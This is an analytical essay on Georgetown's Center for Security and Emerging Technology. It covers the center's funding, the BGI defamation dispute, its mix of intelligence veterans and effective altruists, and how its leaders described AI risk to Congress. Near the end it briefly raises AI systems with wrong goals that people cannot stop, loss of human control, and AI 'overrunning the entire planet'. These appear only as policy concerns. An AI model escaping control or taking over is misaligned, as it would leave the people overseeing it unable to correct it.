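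When a researcher has a conflict of interest, the project lead and the director of people and operations can add a disclosure to the report or take the researcher off the project. Recusal works when colleagues do not share the conflict, but it cannot work for conflicts involving the main funder. If everyone whose salary depended on Open Philanthropy withdrew from subjects that Open Philanthropy cared about, CSET would have almost nobody left to study AI, and the managers who decide on recusals would have to withdraw too. The only remedy left for a donor of this size is to tell readers about the money, which CSET does in its public donor list.

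The rules are therefore best at restraining a donor who wants something specific, such as a favorable paper about its products. That makes them more useful against some of CSET's newer corporate donors than against Open Philanthropy.

### The BGI dispute

Georgetown's most public test as a host came from a Chinese company. On May 9, 2024, CSET published a report by Anna Puglisi on BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, and MGI, a maker of sequencing equipment that describes itself as independent of BGI. Puglisi had been the US government's national counterintelligence officer for East Asia before becoming a senior fellow at CSET, which she left shortly before the report came out. She found that most shareholders of both companies had direct or indirect ties to the Chinese Communist Party, that state funds had invested in both, and that their leaders had overlapping roles in the state.

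BGI's lawyers wrote to her on June 17, accusing her of defamation and asking her and CSET to retract the paper. MGI's lawyers sent a letter in July. BGI maintained that it was a private company and compared the state's investment in it to American public pension funds buying shares. The Pentagon had already put BGI on a list of Chinese military companies.

In September, Puglisi (2024) said in her *Testimony before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party* that Georgetown had not given her the support it had promised and had "refused to indemnify my defense". Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked why CSET was not defending her, according to the transcript in the committee's *How the CCP Uses the Law to Silence Critics* (2024). Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, offered to contact Georgetown himself. Puglisi told him that honoring "the indemnity clause would be a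 good start".

Murdick replied on LinkedIn after the hearing that CSET and Georgetown stood "fully behind the report" and would defend it and its authors if the letters led to legal action, according to National Review's *Ex-Georgetown Researcher Claims School Has Withheld Support amid Chinese Biotech Firm’s Threats* (2024). He said they had already told Puglisi this, and that she had chosen to hire her own lawyer and declined the university's legal help, which remained available.

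Both accounts can be true, because Georgetown was offering its own lawyers and Puglisi apparently wanted it to pay for hers. As National Review pointed out, a university's interests may not match its employee's. A university might, for instance, accept a correction to end an expensive case, while the author might think the correction would ruin her reputation. Timing was also a problem, because Murdick promised representation in litigation and Puglisi had been answering threatening letters since June without being sued.

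Threatening letters alone can be expensive. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that several Chinese companies have threatened, spent 219,000 Australian dollars on China-related legal matters in a year, nearly 2% of its budget, according to *Chinese Companies Use Legal Threats to Halt Foreign Research* (2025), a New York Times article. A small organization may also lose its insurance. The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, told the hearing that this had happened to the head of an American manufacturing association after the Chinese carmaker BYD sued him. Georgetown could absorb such costs far more easily than a new nonprofit with 50 staff, but universities can be sued too. At the end of 2024 a British judge allowed a clothing company's defamation case against Sheffield Hallam University to proceed, although British law is more favorable to such claims than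 American law.

Puglisi also complained about CSET itself. She testified that her paper had met "scathing opposition" inside the center, although five peer reviewers had read it and the fact check had raised no problems. Colleagues told her she was not flexible in her thinking and called some of her points a "dog-whistle". She said CSET had asked her to remove criticism of the Western financial databases that other CSET papers relied on. She found it curious that the internal comments resembled the objections of the companies' lawyers. Murdick answered that reviews at CSET were difficult, and that this kind of work needed them.

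The resemblance proves little, because a good reviewer looks for the objections a hostile lawyer would raise. CSET also published the paper, and Murdick later said that a careful review had found no evidence against its conclusions. "Dog-whistle" is harder to defend as a comment on method. BGI, which was threatening the center's former researcher, quoted this internal criticism to National Review as evidence against the report.

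Puglisi blamed "elite capture", meaning that influential Americans and their institutions had come to serve China's interests. She listed university leaders who want tuition money among the people with something to lose from a harder line on China, but offered no evidence that this had influenced Georgetown's decision. Still, a university has to consider its students, partners and reputation in many countries, and a center that relies on it for protection has to accommodate those interests as well as its donors'.

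The hearing arguably threatened CSET's security identity more than any article about effective altruism, because a former counterintelligence officer told a committee devoted to China that the center had treated China as a "neutral actor". The damage does not seem to have lasted, since the committee's chairman later gave the keynote at CSET's conference on the Chinese military's use of AI. By February 2025 BGI had not taken legal action, so Georgetown had not had to show how much legal help it would provide.

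BGI was also easy for a university to refuse. It was not one of CSET's listed donors, and withdrawing a paper at its request would have embarrassed Georgetown in front of Congress and its own faculty. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, could have declined to renew its funding if a finding displeased it, and Georgetown's lawyers could not have stopped it. No dispute of that kind has become public.

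## Who was hired: government veterans and people from effective altruism

On its page for the founding grant, Open Philanthropy named eight members of CSET's first team. Five had served in government, one had advised agencies as a consultant, one was an academic, and one came from Open Philanthropy.

| Name | First role at CSET | Earlier career |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | Director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) |
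| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | IARPA program manager; chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security; Chan Zuckerberg Initiative |
| William Hannas | Lead analyst | Senior CIA officer and main China science analyst in its open-source branch |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | State Department and National Security Council; 15 years as a judge on the appeals court for the armed forces |
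| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Pentagon official for cyber policy and arms control; Harvard |
| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Consultant to Homeland Security, the Joint Staff and other agencies; Gartner |
| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Georgetown teacher and author of a book on cybersecurity and statecraft |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy |

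Only two of the eight, Matheny and Toner, had well-documented ties to effective altruism, but as director and director of strategy they probably had more say than anyone else over what the center studied. Matheny, who did the hiring, was also one of the five government veterans.

The funder's page lists only some of the first team. In his interview with Georgetown University, Matheny also mentioned recruits from two leading AI companies: DeepMind's principal for research and strategy, and OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Their omission makes the team look a little more like a group of former officials than it was.

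A fuller team page, which LittleSis copied in late 2019 or 2020, lists many more veterans. Sue Gordon had been principal deputy director of national intelligence, the second-ranking post in US intelligence, until August 2019. Stephanie O'Sullivan had held the post before her. Robert Cardillo had run the agency that analyzes satellite imagery, and John Bansemer had retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant general. Gordon, O'Sullivan and Cardillo were distinguished fellows, a title that CSET also gave to people with demanding jobs elsewhere, such as Reginald Brothers, chief technology officer of the government contractor Peraton. The distinguished fellows probably contributed advice and introductions more often than research.

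CSET's reputation as a center of government veterans was accurate for its senior staff, but many of its researchers had never worked for a government agency. Zachary Arnold came from a corporate law firm, Catherine Aiken had just finished a doctorate in political science, and Dakota Cary was still a master's student at Georgetown.

### What former officials brought

Matheny described the value of contacts in Statecraft's *How to Predict the Future* (2023), an interview about his career. A policy may take years to succeed or fail, and even then nobody can easily isolate one person's contribution, so people in the policy world choose and promote colleagues largely on personal trust. A new research center has the same problem. An official cannot wait five years to see whether its first paper was right, but she can ask someone she used to work with.

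Matheny recruited people who already trusted him. At IARPA he had wanted to test whether groups of ordinary forecasters could predict world events better than experts. He told Statecraft that three of his superiors, James Clapper, Cardillo and O'Sullivan, had protected this research. Two of the three became fellows at CSET. Murdick had worked at IARPA too, and Jamie Baker had advised it on international law and norms for new technology.

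Former officials had also held security clearances. Every IARPA program manager needed a top-secret clearance with access to specially protected intelligence. Someone who has read classified analysis has some idea of what it covers and where public research could add something, though nobody needs a clearance to write a public report. Hannas's office at the CIA, for example, worked from open sources, and he had earlier monitored Asian-language publications for the government. He therefore already knew what an intelligence analyst could do with a Chinese journal, a skill CSET needed for its work on China.

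Veterans also knew what a busy office could use. Matheny recalled that National Security Council staff made some of the country's most consequential decisions while short of sleep and food. They had little time to read, and a formal estimate from the intelligence agencies could take months. Some readers wanted a single page, while others had staff who would read 200. CSET followed a model that officials knew, hiring people from RAND and making its reports look like RAND's, down to the font.

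Reputation was the hardest of these assets for a newcomer to acquire, and the only one Open Philanthropy said it had checked. Open Philanthropy called its confidential conversations about Matheny "effectively reference checks", but did not say whom it consulted or whether anyone had doubts.

Hiring former officials is consistent with either kind of distance from effective altruism, but it probably moved the center's outlook away from its funder's. Hannas had spent years on Chinese science for the CIA and Sulmeyer had worked on cyber operations at the Pentagon, and neither was likely to drop those interests because a foundation in San Francisco worried about advanced AI. Even if Matheny had wanted such people only for their credibility, he would have had to accept their priorities too.

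### Matheny's two careers

Matheny came to effective altruism's central question through public health. He told an audience of effective altruists that he had planned to become an architect until he came across a 1993 World Bank report that compared health programs by how much illness and death each dollar prevented (Matheny, 2017). Some could save a life for less than about $1,000, and the best were far more cost-effective than the worst. He went to work on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV instead.

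Then in 2002 scientists built a virus from scratch for the first time. It was polio, which already had a vaccine, but Matheny and his colleagues feared that someone would use the method to recreate smallpox or the 1918 influenza. He shifted his work from natural diseases to engineered ones, and then to other risks from new technology.

In *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*, published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, Matheny (2007) applied the methods of health economics to human extinction. He argued that preventing extinction could be worth a great deal even if it was very unlikely to happen, because it would also rule out all future human lives. As an example, he estimated how cost-effective it would be to prevent the impact of an asteroid large enough to kill everyone.

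To illustrate the argument with invented figures, suppose a program costs $10 billion and reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million. If only the roughly 8 billion people now alive count, it saves 8,000 lives on average, at $1.25 million each, which is poor value compared with malaria treatment. If 8 trillion people will live in the future if extinction is avoided, and their lives count equally, it saves 8 million lives on average, at $1,250 each. The conclusion depends almost entirely on whether future people count and how many we guess there will be.

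Matheny was at Johns Hopkins University when he wrote the paper. He later worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a center for the study of existential risk led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, from 2009 to 2010. Some accounts call him its director of research, but the institute itself gave his title as research associate. Before he joined, he had also written an article for a policy audience with Sandberg and Ćirković, *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction* (2008), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

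Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 and directed it from 2015 to 2018. He told effective altruists in 2017 that he had chosen government because researchers such as Bostrom were smarter than he was, and he thought he could do more good by getting money to them. IARPA could offer larger sums than most charities. One of its biologists had more than $50 million for a program to detect dangerous DNA sequences before anyone could manufacture them.

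Matheny's concern about catastrophe shaped how he ran IARPA. Such research agencies judge proposals by a standard list of questions, such as what a project will cost and what difference it will make. Matheny told Statecraft that IARPA added questions about what rivals might do. It asked how long a major competitor or a terrorist group would need to turn the technology into a weapon, and how a foreign intelligence service might misread the program. It also asked, if someone leaked, stole or copied the technology, "would we regret having developed it?" He thought it prudent to assume at least a 10% chance that a prized classified technology would be stolen.

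These questions help explain how Matheny could be credible to both sides. To effective altruists, they were a way to avoid creating new catastrophic risks, while intelligence officers could correctly see them as ordinary caution about spies. Matheny did not need to translate between two sets of beliefs, because on this subject both led to the same precautions. He had also managed budgets and answered for results in government, experience that a philosopher with the same worries would lack.

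The two groups were already in contact. As IARPA's director, Matheny visited his old workplace, the Future of Humanity Institute, and discussed biosecurity, AI safety and policy on existential risk. The institute wrote that it had been advising IARPA on existential risk "for some time". American intelligence was thus a little more familiar with the subject than CSET's later wording might suggest.

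### What Matheny told effective altruists

The 2017 talk is the most useful record of how Matheny spoke to sympathizers before he founded CSET, a think tank, less than two years later. He urged them to take government jobs, even for two or five years. He calculated that a junior budget official with a 10% chance of affecting a $10 billion decision influences $1 billion in expectation. He said that government was "nowhere near the saturation point" for effective altruists and invited listeners to contact him about jobs in national security or catastrophic risk. He also recommended think tanks as a way to influence officials from outside government.

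Critics have since treated the talk as a plan. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force against Trump's AI* (2025), an unnamed former Defense Department official said Matheny had been "very deliberate about inserting personnel" who shared his fears about AI into government and its contractors. A spokesperson for RAND, which Matheny now leads, replied that he considered a wide range of views essential and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service.

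The talk supports part of the accusation. Matheny wanted people with the movement's aims in positions of influence, and he named think tanks among those positions, which is good evidence that he saw an organization like CSET as a means to altruistic ends. But he was a serving intelligence official speaking at a public event, and he joked that he had brought no slides because getting them through government review was so hard, so the talk is poor evidence of concealment. The founding list does not fit the accusation well either, since everyone on it except Toner had made their career without any visible help from the movement.

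Matheny's official biographies are less specific about his time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The introduction to *Government driven science and technology*, his 2016 talk at another conference of effective altruists, named the institute and said his work there had focused on existential risk. CSET's *Jason Matheny* and the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) submitted to a congressional hearing list only "Oxford University". Short biographies often name a large university instead of the institute within it, but CSET's version did name the Center for Biosecurity and the Applied Physics Laboratory, whose names fit a security career.

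Leaving out the institute's name looks like a choice made with officials in mind, though a mild one. Eaves (2017) had already mentioned the institute in a profile for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, so anyone curious could have found the connection. The name was also left out for a friendlier audience. In October 2019, Matheny lectured at Cambridge for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk on the new center's approach to AI and US national security. The Oxford post would have been an excellent credential there, but the notice from CSER (2019) used the same wording about "Oxford University".

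### Murdick and Toner

Murdick had the most conventional security career of the three directors. He trained as a physicist and had worked in intelligence analysis and software development. According to CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*, he co-founded an IARPA office for "anticipatory intelligence", the effort to spot developments before they become obvious, and his interests include forecasting how research turns into new capabilities. Between government and CSET, he ran science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan. His official biographies don't mention any work on existential risk or ties to effective altruism.

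He also led CSET the longest, for about four and a half years, compared with a little over two for Matheny. So for more than half of its existence, the center has had a director whose public record is entirely in government and data science. His long tenure is evidence against the view that effective altruists ran CSET from the top, though it is weaker evidence because Toner remained in charge of strategy throughout.

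Toner took almost the opposite route to Matheny, starting in the movement and gaining security credentials later. She encountered effective altruism as a chemical engineering student in Melbourne, then worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell and for Open Philanthropy. In 2017 she recommended a $260,000 grant to help Danzig, the former Navy secretary, publish a manuscript on the risks of advanced technologies. Open Philanthropy would later use Danzig's argument to justify CSET.

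In 2018 she spent nine months in Beijing, studying Chinese and researching AI and defense for a center at Oxford. In June 2019, a few months after CSET opened, she testified before a congressional commission on China. She completed a master's degree in security studies at Georgetown in 2021 while directing CSET's strategy. CSET (2025) credited her with running a multimillion-dollar grant program for technical research. Her part in the OpenAI board dispute of 2023 made her far better known than either of her predecessors.

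CSET has not hidden where she came from. The second sentence of her current biography names Open Philanthropy, though the biography does not mention effective altruism. She gave her fullest recent description of the relationship to ChinaTalk, placing herself in both the AI safety community and the policy world. She used neither label when CSET interviewed her about her appointment in 2025. Asked what had drawn her to the center, she said that decision-makers had lacked independent, technically informed analysis, and that by 2019 it was clear AI would matter more and more to national security.

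That is a narrower case than the one her former employer made in 2019, which rested on accidents, arms races and the long-term effects of advanced AI. Toner could believe both, but someone who had read only her interview would have no reason to guess that CSET's founding grant came from a program on the risks of advanced AI.

Toner said that the mission would stay the same under her and that she wanted to keep Murdick's practice of having no house view. CSET's researchers can disagree "even on hot-button issues". This is useful for a director with her background, because she can hold strong opinions about advanced AI without asking a specialist in military procurement to share them. It also limits what anyone can infer about CSET from her beliefs, although a director can still decide which posts to fill.

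Toner also explained why the old division between the two camps may matter less now. Researchers once had to choose between concrete questions about fairly basic AI and abstract speculation about advanced systems. By 2025, she said, they could often do "concrete, grounded work" on advanced systems that already existed or would soon. Analysts with no interest in effective altruism had little reason in 2019 to study the systems that worried the funder, but now they can hardly avoid them.

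### The staff and advisers today

CSET's *Our Team* page listed 56 people in July 2026, seven of them non-resident fellows or affiliates. Three of the eight founders named by Open Philanthropy were still there. Toner was director, Hannas was still lead analyst, and Sulmeyer had become a faculty affiliate. Matheny, Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra, an early senior fellow, had left for the Biden White House.

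The page also no longer listed any distinguished fellows. Most of the researchers were analysts, data specialists and research fellows. The page gave job titles but few career histories, so it didn't show how many had worked in government, but CSET evidently no longer relies on having famous former officials on its staff. It can point to its own record, and several early recruits have been promoted. Aiken, for example, started as a survey specialist and now directs data science and research.

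Some researchers' titles still show links to the defense world. Owen Daniels and Sam Bresnick hold fellowships named after Andrew W. Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for four decades. In 2017, Matheny told effective altruists that this office, which studied security problems decades ahead, was among the most important in government.

The well-known names are now on a new advisory board, which CSET announced in October 2025, the month after Toner took over. According to CSET's *Advisory Board* pages, Alan Estevez spent 36 years at the Defense Department, rising to second-ranking official for acquisition and logistics. He later ran the Commerce Department bureau that controls exports of advanced chips. Michael Brown led the Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology, and was earlier chief executive of the security company Symantec. Sarah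 Sewall held senior posts at the State and Defense Departments and now works at IQT, the investment firm that Gordon helped create for the CIA. Lauren Bedula runs the national-security technology practice at a Washington consultancy.

None of these four is known as an effective altruist. CSET must have planned the board before Toner's first month in charge, so it was not simply a response to her appointment. But Toner cannot vouch for the center with her own years in intelligence, as Matheny and Murdick could. She has testified and briefed officials many times but has never been one, so a board of former defense leaders can reassure a Pentagon reader who knows her mainly from the news about OpenAI.

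CSET's staffing has moved closer to advanced AI, the subject that led Open Philanthropy to fund the center in 2019. In 2026 CSET advertised a senior post, Frontier AI Research Lead, to develop and run projects on the most advanced systems. Much like other fellowships at the center, the job also involved briefing policymakers, working with the data team and managing junior analysts.

### Fellows from the Horizon Institute

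A few people came to CSET through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy also helped fund. Horizon recruits people with technical skills, pays for their fellowships in government offices and think tanks, and hopes that many will stay in policy. Bordelon reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for what became Horizon's first group of fellows, and that Horizon's website listed CSET among the think tanks where they worked.

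People also moved from CSET to Horizon, a nonprofit linked to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Horizon's co-founder and senior director for programs had both worked at CSET, and that Matheny had once been on Horizon's advisory board. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon another $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's short stints in government and interest in junior posts closely resemble Matheny's advice from 2017.

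This arrangement complicates CSET's account of its funding. An outside fellow is useful to a center and costs it little. If Horizon pays the fellow directly, the money need not pass through Georgetown and may not appear on CSET's donor list. Open Philanthropy could then support work at CSET without giving it a grant. The sums are probably small, because CSET is unlikely to have had more than a handful of fellows at a time. The Washington Examiner counted 15 placements in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats, and other fellows went to federal agencies, RAND and the Heritage Foundation.

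Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not screen applicants for ideology and leaves the host in charge of a fellow's work. A person close to the institute told the newspaper that fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, still objected to fellows working on policies their funders have an interest in.

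His objection applies less directly to a think tank, where fellows can write papers but not draft laws. Even without screening applicants for their beliefs, a fellowship with Horizon's funders and founders will attract people from the same circles. At CSET, though, such a fellow would have worked with colleagues from the CIA and the Pentagon and would have had to persuade them.

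## How CSET described AI risk to both parties

CSET's staff included intelligence veterans and people from effective altruism, but many of the officials they briefed belonged to neither group. The center mostly talked to those officials about security. But its language has changed a good deal since 2019, when Matheny mentioned "new risks" at the launch without naming any. In April 2026, Toner warned a Senate committee about AI "overrunning the entire planet".

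### The same concerns in different words

Open Philanthropy set out its concerns on its 2019 page for CSET's founding grant. The table compares that page with Georgetown University's launch announcement, CSET's mission statements, and later descriptions by CSET staff. The staff descriptions include testimony to two Senate subcommittees: *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick* (2023) and *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024).

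| Concern | Funder's grant page, 2019 | CSET's launch and mission statements | CSET's later reports, events and testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that fails | "Accidents" and "emergent effects" | "New risks" and "hazards" | Systems that are "failure-prone, unreliable, and opaque" |
| Rivalry between countries | "Arms-race dynamics" and "use it or lose it" first strikes | "National security implications" | "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition" |
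| People who abuse AI | "Deliberate misuse" | Not mentioned separately | Phishing, disinformation, drug production and human trafficking |
| AI far beyond today's | "Potential risks from advanced AI" | Not mentioned | "More nebulous" threats in 2023; "literal human extinction" in 2024 |
| What officials need | To internalize concern about accidents | "Nonpartisan", "data-driven" analysis | "Rigorous analysis" for "high-stakes decisions" |

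Open Philanthropy's page did not mention extinction or existential risk either. It named dangers that defense officials already knew from nuclear weapons, so the funder had put its concerns in security terms before CSET published anything.

CSET described the accident problem in more practical terms than Danzig had. Its 2023 annual report listed testing, standards and auditing among the subjects it studied in response to unreliable AI. An official can order a test of an unreliable system before buying it, but not of an emergent effect like an arms race, which depends on how other countries react. CSET's wording gave officials something to do, but it left out Danzig's point that a whole system can go wrong even when each part works.

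CSET also described alignment plainly. AI researchers use the term for making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, and CSET's technical research grant program funded work on making "increasingly general-purpose AI systems operate as intended". This wording is accurate and would not alarm a procurement officer, but it omits the reason many effective altruists care about the problem, which is that people might be unable to stop a very capable system with the wrong goals.

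The largest change was in how CSET described rivalry with China, which it presented as a competition one side could win rather than an arms race that endangers both. Open Philanthropy had warned against the single-minded pursuit of technological superiority, yet CSET called its first Spring Symposium, in April 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". A conference title is partly advertising, and Toner still listed "responsible global competition" among the center's founding questions in an interview with CSET that year. But the title is hard to read as Open Philanthropy's concern in different words, because it encourages the pursuit Open Philanthropy had warned against.

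CSET's China specialists presented human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), as something a rival wanted. In December 2023, Huey-Meei Chang briefed senators on China's efforts to build AGI at a forum that two Democrats and two Republicans had organized. In its annual report for 2025, CSET said its specialists were "raising the banner" about China's "aggressive pursuit" of AGI. This framing gave officials who would have ignored a warning about AGI itself a reason to listen. But it left out the possibility that AGI would be dangerous whoever built it, and it could encourage a race.

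CSET sometimes drew on military practice for policy ideas as well as language. In *Time* in November 2023, Murdick and his colleague Emelia Probasco pointed out that the American military entrusts powerful weapons to hundreds of thousands of service members and limits the danger by regulating the technology, the people who use it and their units. They suggested that the government regulate AI the same way.

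A small change in how CSET describes its mission may also matter. CSET promised "data-driven analysis" in its reports for 2023 and 2024, but "rigorous analysis" in its 2025 report, the first under Toner. Researchers can count contracts, patents and job changes, but they have no data on systems that don't exist yet. CSET's 2025 workshop on automating AI research had to rely heavily on experts who strongly disagreed with one another. "Rigorous" describes that kind of work better, though CSET did not explain the change, which may have been only stylistic.

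### How the center works with both parties

Matheny said CSET chose AI as its first subject because "demand for policy analysis has grown much faster than the supply". Much of CSET's method follows from that shortage. Its staff answer questions that officials already have and supply data, but they do not lobby, which the center's funding policy forbids.

Data suits a center that addresses both parties because people can use it without agreeing on a policy. CSET's Supply Chain Explorer, an online tool, shows where China has made progress in manufacturing its own chips and where the United States still leads. Senators can use it whether they want tighter limits on chip sales or think the limits have failed. In 2024 the center also launched AGORA, a database of AI laws, regulations and standards, which is as useful to opponents of regulation as to supporters.

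CSET has no house view, so its researchers can reach different conclusions in public. In September 2024, Toner disputed the idea that any regulation would hand China the lead, writing that Chinese developers were "far from being poised to overtake the United States". In its report for 2025, the center's China team warned that China's varied approach to advanced AI could threaten American leadership. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model in the meantime, so some of the difference may reflect new evidence. Still, lawmakers who want to regulate AI companies can use Toner's assessment, while those who fear slowing the companies down can use her colleagues' warning.

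The practice also protects the center when its researchers take sides. In 2025 Jessica Ji, Vikram Venkatram and Mina Narayanan wrote in *The Hill* that Congress would "shoot itself in the foot" by imposing a moratorium on state AI regulation. CSET could say that the three analysts spoke for themselves, although it reprinted the passage in its annual report. Their argument, typical of the center, was that a moratorium would stifle American innovation and might endanger national security. It did not depend on convincing anyone that AI could cause a catastrophe.

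CSET's annual reports give some idea of how much contact with officials this has produced, though the figures have become less complete.

| Year | Briefings | Testimony | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | More than 300 | 8 | More than 50 reports, 50 blog posts and commentaries, and 25 translations |
| 2024 | "Hundreds", including some for industry | 4 witnesses listed | More than 80 analyses and dozens of translations |
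| 2025 | No total given | 2 witnesses listed | No total given |

The testimony figures for 2024 and 2025 come from CSET's lists of highlights, so the decline may be smaller than it looks. Two of the four witnesses in 2024 appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, and the other two before Senate committees. The center also counted more than 600 engagements with decision-makers for 2023. None of these totals separates Republicans from Democrats.

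### Who used the work

CSET's record with Democrats is strongest on chips and investment. It says its early research on semiconductor supply chains helped lay the groundwork for the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and that President Biden's order on investment in Chinese technology reflected some of the policies its researchers had recommended. It also says its work on chipmaking equipment informed thinking "across multiple administrations". CSET opened in 2019 and wrote this in 2023, so those administrations must be Trump's first and Biden's.

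The evidence of CSET's influence in Trump's second term is more mixed. Its workforce team responded to the administration's request for information on high-skilled immigration, but that does not show that anyone used the response. Owen Daniels told BBC News that parts of the administration's AI Action Plan were promising and in line with earlier CSET recommendations, though the administration could have reached the same conclusions without CSET. The center also says it directly informed the Pentagon's AI policies in 2025, but doesn't name a policy.

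Republicans in Congress left a clearer record of engaging with CSET. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, spoke at CSET's conference in October 2025, and Republican-led committees heard witnesses from the center in May 2025, July 2025 and April 2026. The minority party usually chooses some of the witnesses, so Republicans may not have invited all of CSET's.

Chairmen from both parties said, when they introduced Toner, that she had advised policymakers and grantmakers at Open Philanthropy. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did so at a Senate hearing in September 2024 (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024), and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, did so at a House hearing in May 2025 (House Judiciary Committee, *Protecting Our Edge*, 2025). Their wording was so similar that they were probably reading from her biography, so Toner was evidently not trying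 to hide the connection from Congress.

Lawmakers could use Toner's testimony for different purposes. At the May 2025 hearing, she said that export controls on chips had at least shown signs of being "a huge success", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025). Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked her about President Trump's decision to sell American AI chips to China when she testified again in April 2026. His office publicized the question in *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Committee Hearing On China’s Theft* (2026). At the same hearing, a Republican asked her whether beating China was worth it.

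### What Murdick told the Senate in 2023

Murdick testified before a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats in September 2023. Both of its leaders were already alarmed about AI, according to the transcript in the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023). Maggie Hassan, the Democratic chair, said Congress had paid too little attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps terrorists develop unconventional weapons. Mitt Romney, the senior Republican, spoke of "enormous risks to humanity at large" and said he was more terrified than hopeful.

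Murdick was calmer than either of them. In his written testimony he advised officials to ask which technologies existed now or would exist soon, and which would have the largest effects. AI that helped human traffickers deceive their victims, or helped meth producers buy chemicals without alerting the police, needed immediate attention. Murdick called the threats from superintelligent AI "more nebulous", because people did not yet understand the technology's potential or limits. He also thought that recent coverage might exaggerate the danger of chatbots helping amateurs start a pandemic, since anyone with bad intentions could already find scientific protocols online and learn basic laboratory techniques from YouTube.

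He brought up existential risk himself in his opening statement, saying that some people worried about threats they could already observe and others about "anticipated existential risks". He wanted the two communities to find common ground, because how the country handled immediate threats would shape its response to long-term ones. He said that superintelligent systems did not exist and nobody really knew how to build them, but the government still needed research and monitoring so it would know when that might change.

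Romney asked how much time there was to put safeguards in place. Murdick replied that there was no time to waste in gathering information about current harms. He said of Skynet, the hostile computer system in the *Terminator* films, "I think we got some time there," but added that he was not trying to minimize the threat. When Hassan asked whether research on fundamentally safe AI deserved sustained federal money, Murdick said yes.

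Jeff Alstott of RAND, who testified beside Murdick, was more worried. He said more advanced AI would eventually allow a lone actor, without safeguards, to cause "a pandemic killing millions". Alstott wanted operators of very large clusters of AI chips to report them to the government, and someone to have the power to halt the development of unsafe systems. Murdick answered that the information barrier to making a pathogen was already extremely low, and screening orders for synthetic DNA was probably a higher priority. Alstott supported screening too, so they disagreed mainly about how much difference chatbots made.

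The stronger warning came from RAND, which Matheny was running by then. CSET's director, Murdick, played part of it down in front of senators who were eager to hear about the worst cases. With that audience, he had little reason to hide a fear of extinction to avoid seeming strange, so the simpler explanation is that he did not think the danger was close.

### What Toner told Congress from 2024 to 2026

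A year later, Toner was much more direct. At Blumenthal's hearing on the views of AI insiders, she said many people at the leading companies thought AI as smart as humans, or smarter, would be extraordinarily disruptive and, at worst, "could lead to literal human extinction".

Toner wrote in her testimony that many insiders thought AGI was achievable within 10 or 20 years, and some within one to three. She quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe between 10% and 25%. Among people who feared that humans would lose control of AI, some expected extinction, and others thought people might gradually hand over decisions to machines until humans no longer controlled their own future.

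She reported all of this as other people's opinion and said that she herself did not know how long there was to prepare or how hard it would be to control such systems. The subject of the hearing called for this approach, but the approach also let her raise extinction without defending a prediction.

Toner's proposals were modest compared with the danger she described. She wanted disclosure rules for developers of high-stakes AI, research on measuring AI and making it safe, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and clearer liability for harm. She said these measures would also help with problems AI was already causing. A senator who thought AGI was fantasy could support every item on her list. Murdick had looked for common ground in the same way. Toner testified in a personal capacity, so CSET did not have to adopt her proposals.

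The House hearing in May 2025 was about trade secrets, and its title included "Global AI Arms Race". Toner again discussed AGI and superintelligence at the start of her statement, published as CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*. She wrote that chief executives expected AGI within two to five years and that, even if they were too optimistic, such AI would "transform the international order". She concluded that the government had critical national security interests in protecting the leading companies' secrets and in monitoring what those companies were building.

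Monitoring resembles the "transparency requirements" Toner had called for in 2024. Issa said he believed in transparency, but he opened the 2025 hearing by warning that Congress must not force companies to reveal trade secrets in its name. Toner had prepared her written statement before he spoke, though she knew the subject of the hearing. By presenting oversight as a security interest, she could recommend it alongside stronger protection for secrets. This is the clearest example in her testimony of a CSET leader fitting the case for a policy to the audience. She could still make the argument sincerely, since a government would struggle to protect a technology it doesn't understand.

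At the April 2026 hearing on Chinese theft of American technology, Toner spoke about distillation, in which a company uses another company's AI model to help train its own. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether beating China would do any good if AI companies displaced millions of workers and took all of Americans' data, according to IPWatchdog's *Broader Concerns Over AI Emerge in Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2026). Toner told him that, as things stood, the winner of an AI race between the two countries "is the AI". She thought it very important for the American industry to stay ahead of China's, but said the United States would gain nothing if AI took over the planet as a result.

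This time she did not attribute the warning to anyone else, and CSET quoted it in its press release. That danger had not appeared in the center's launch announcement or on its funder's grant page.

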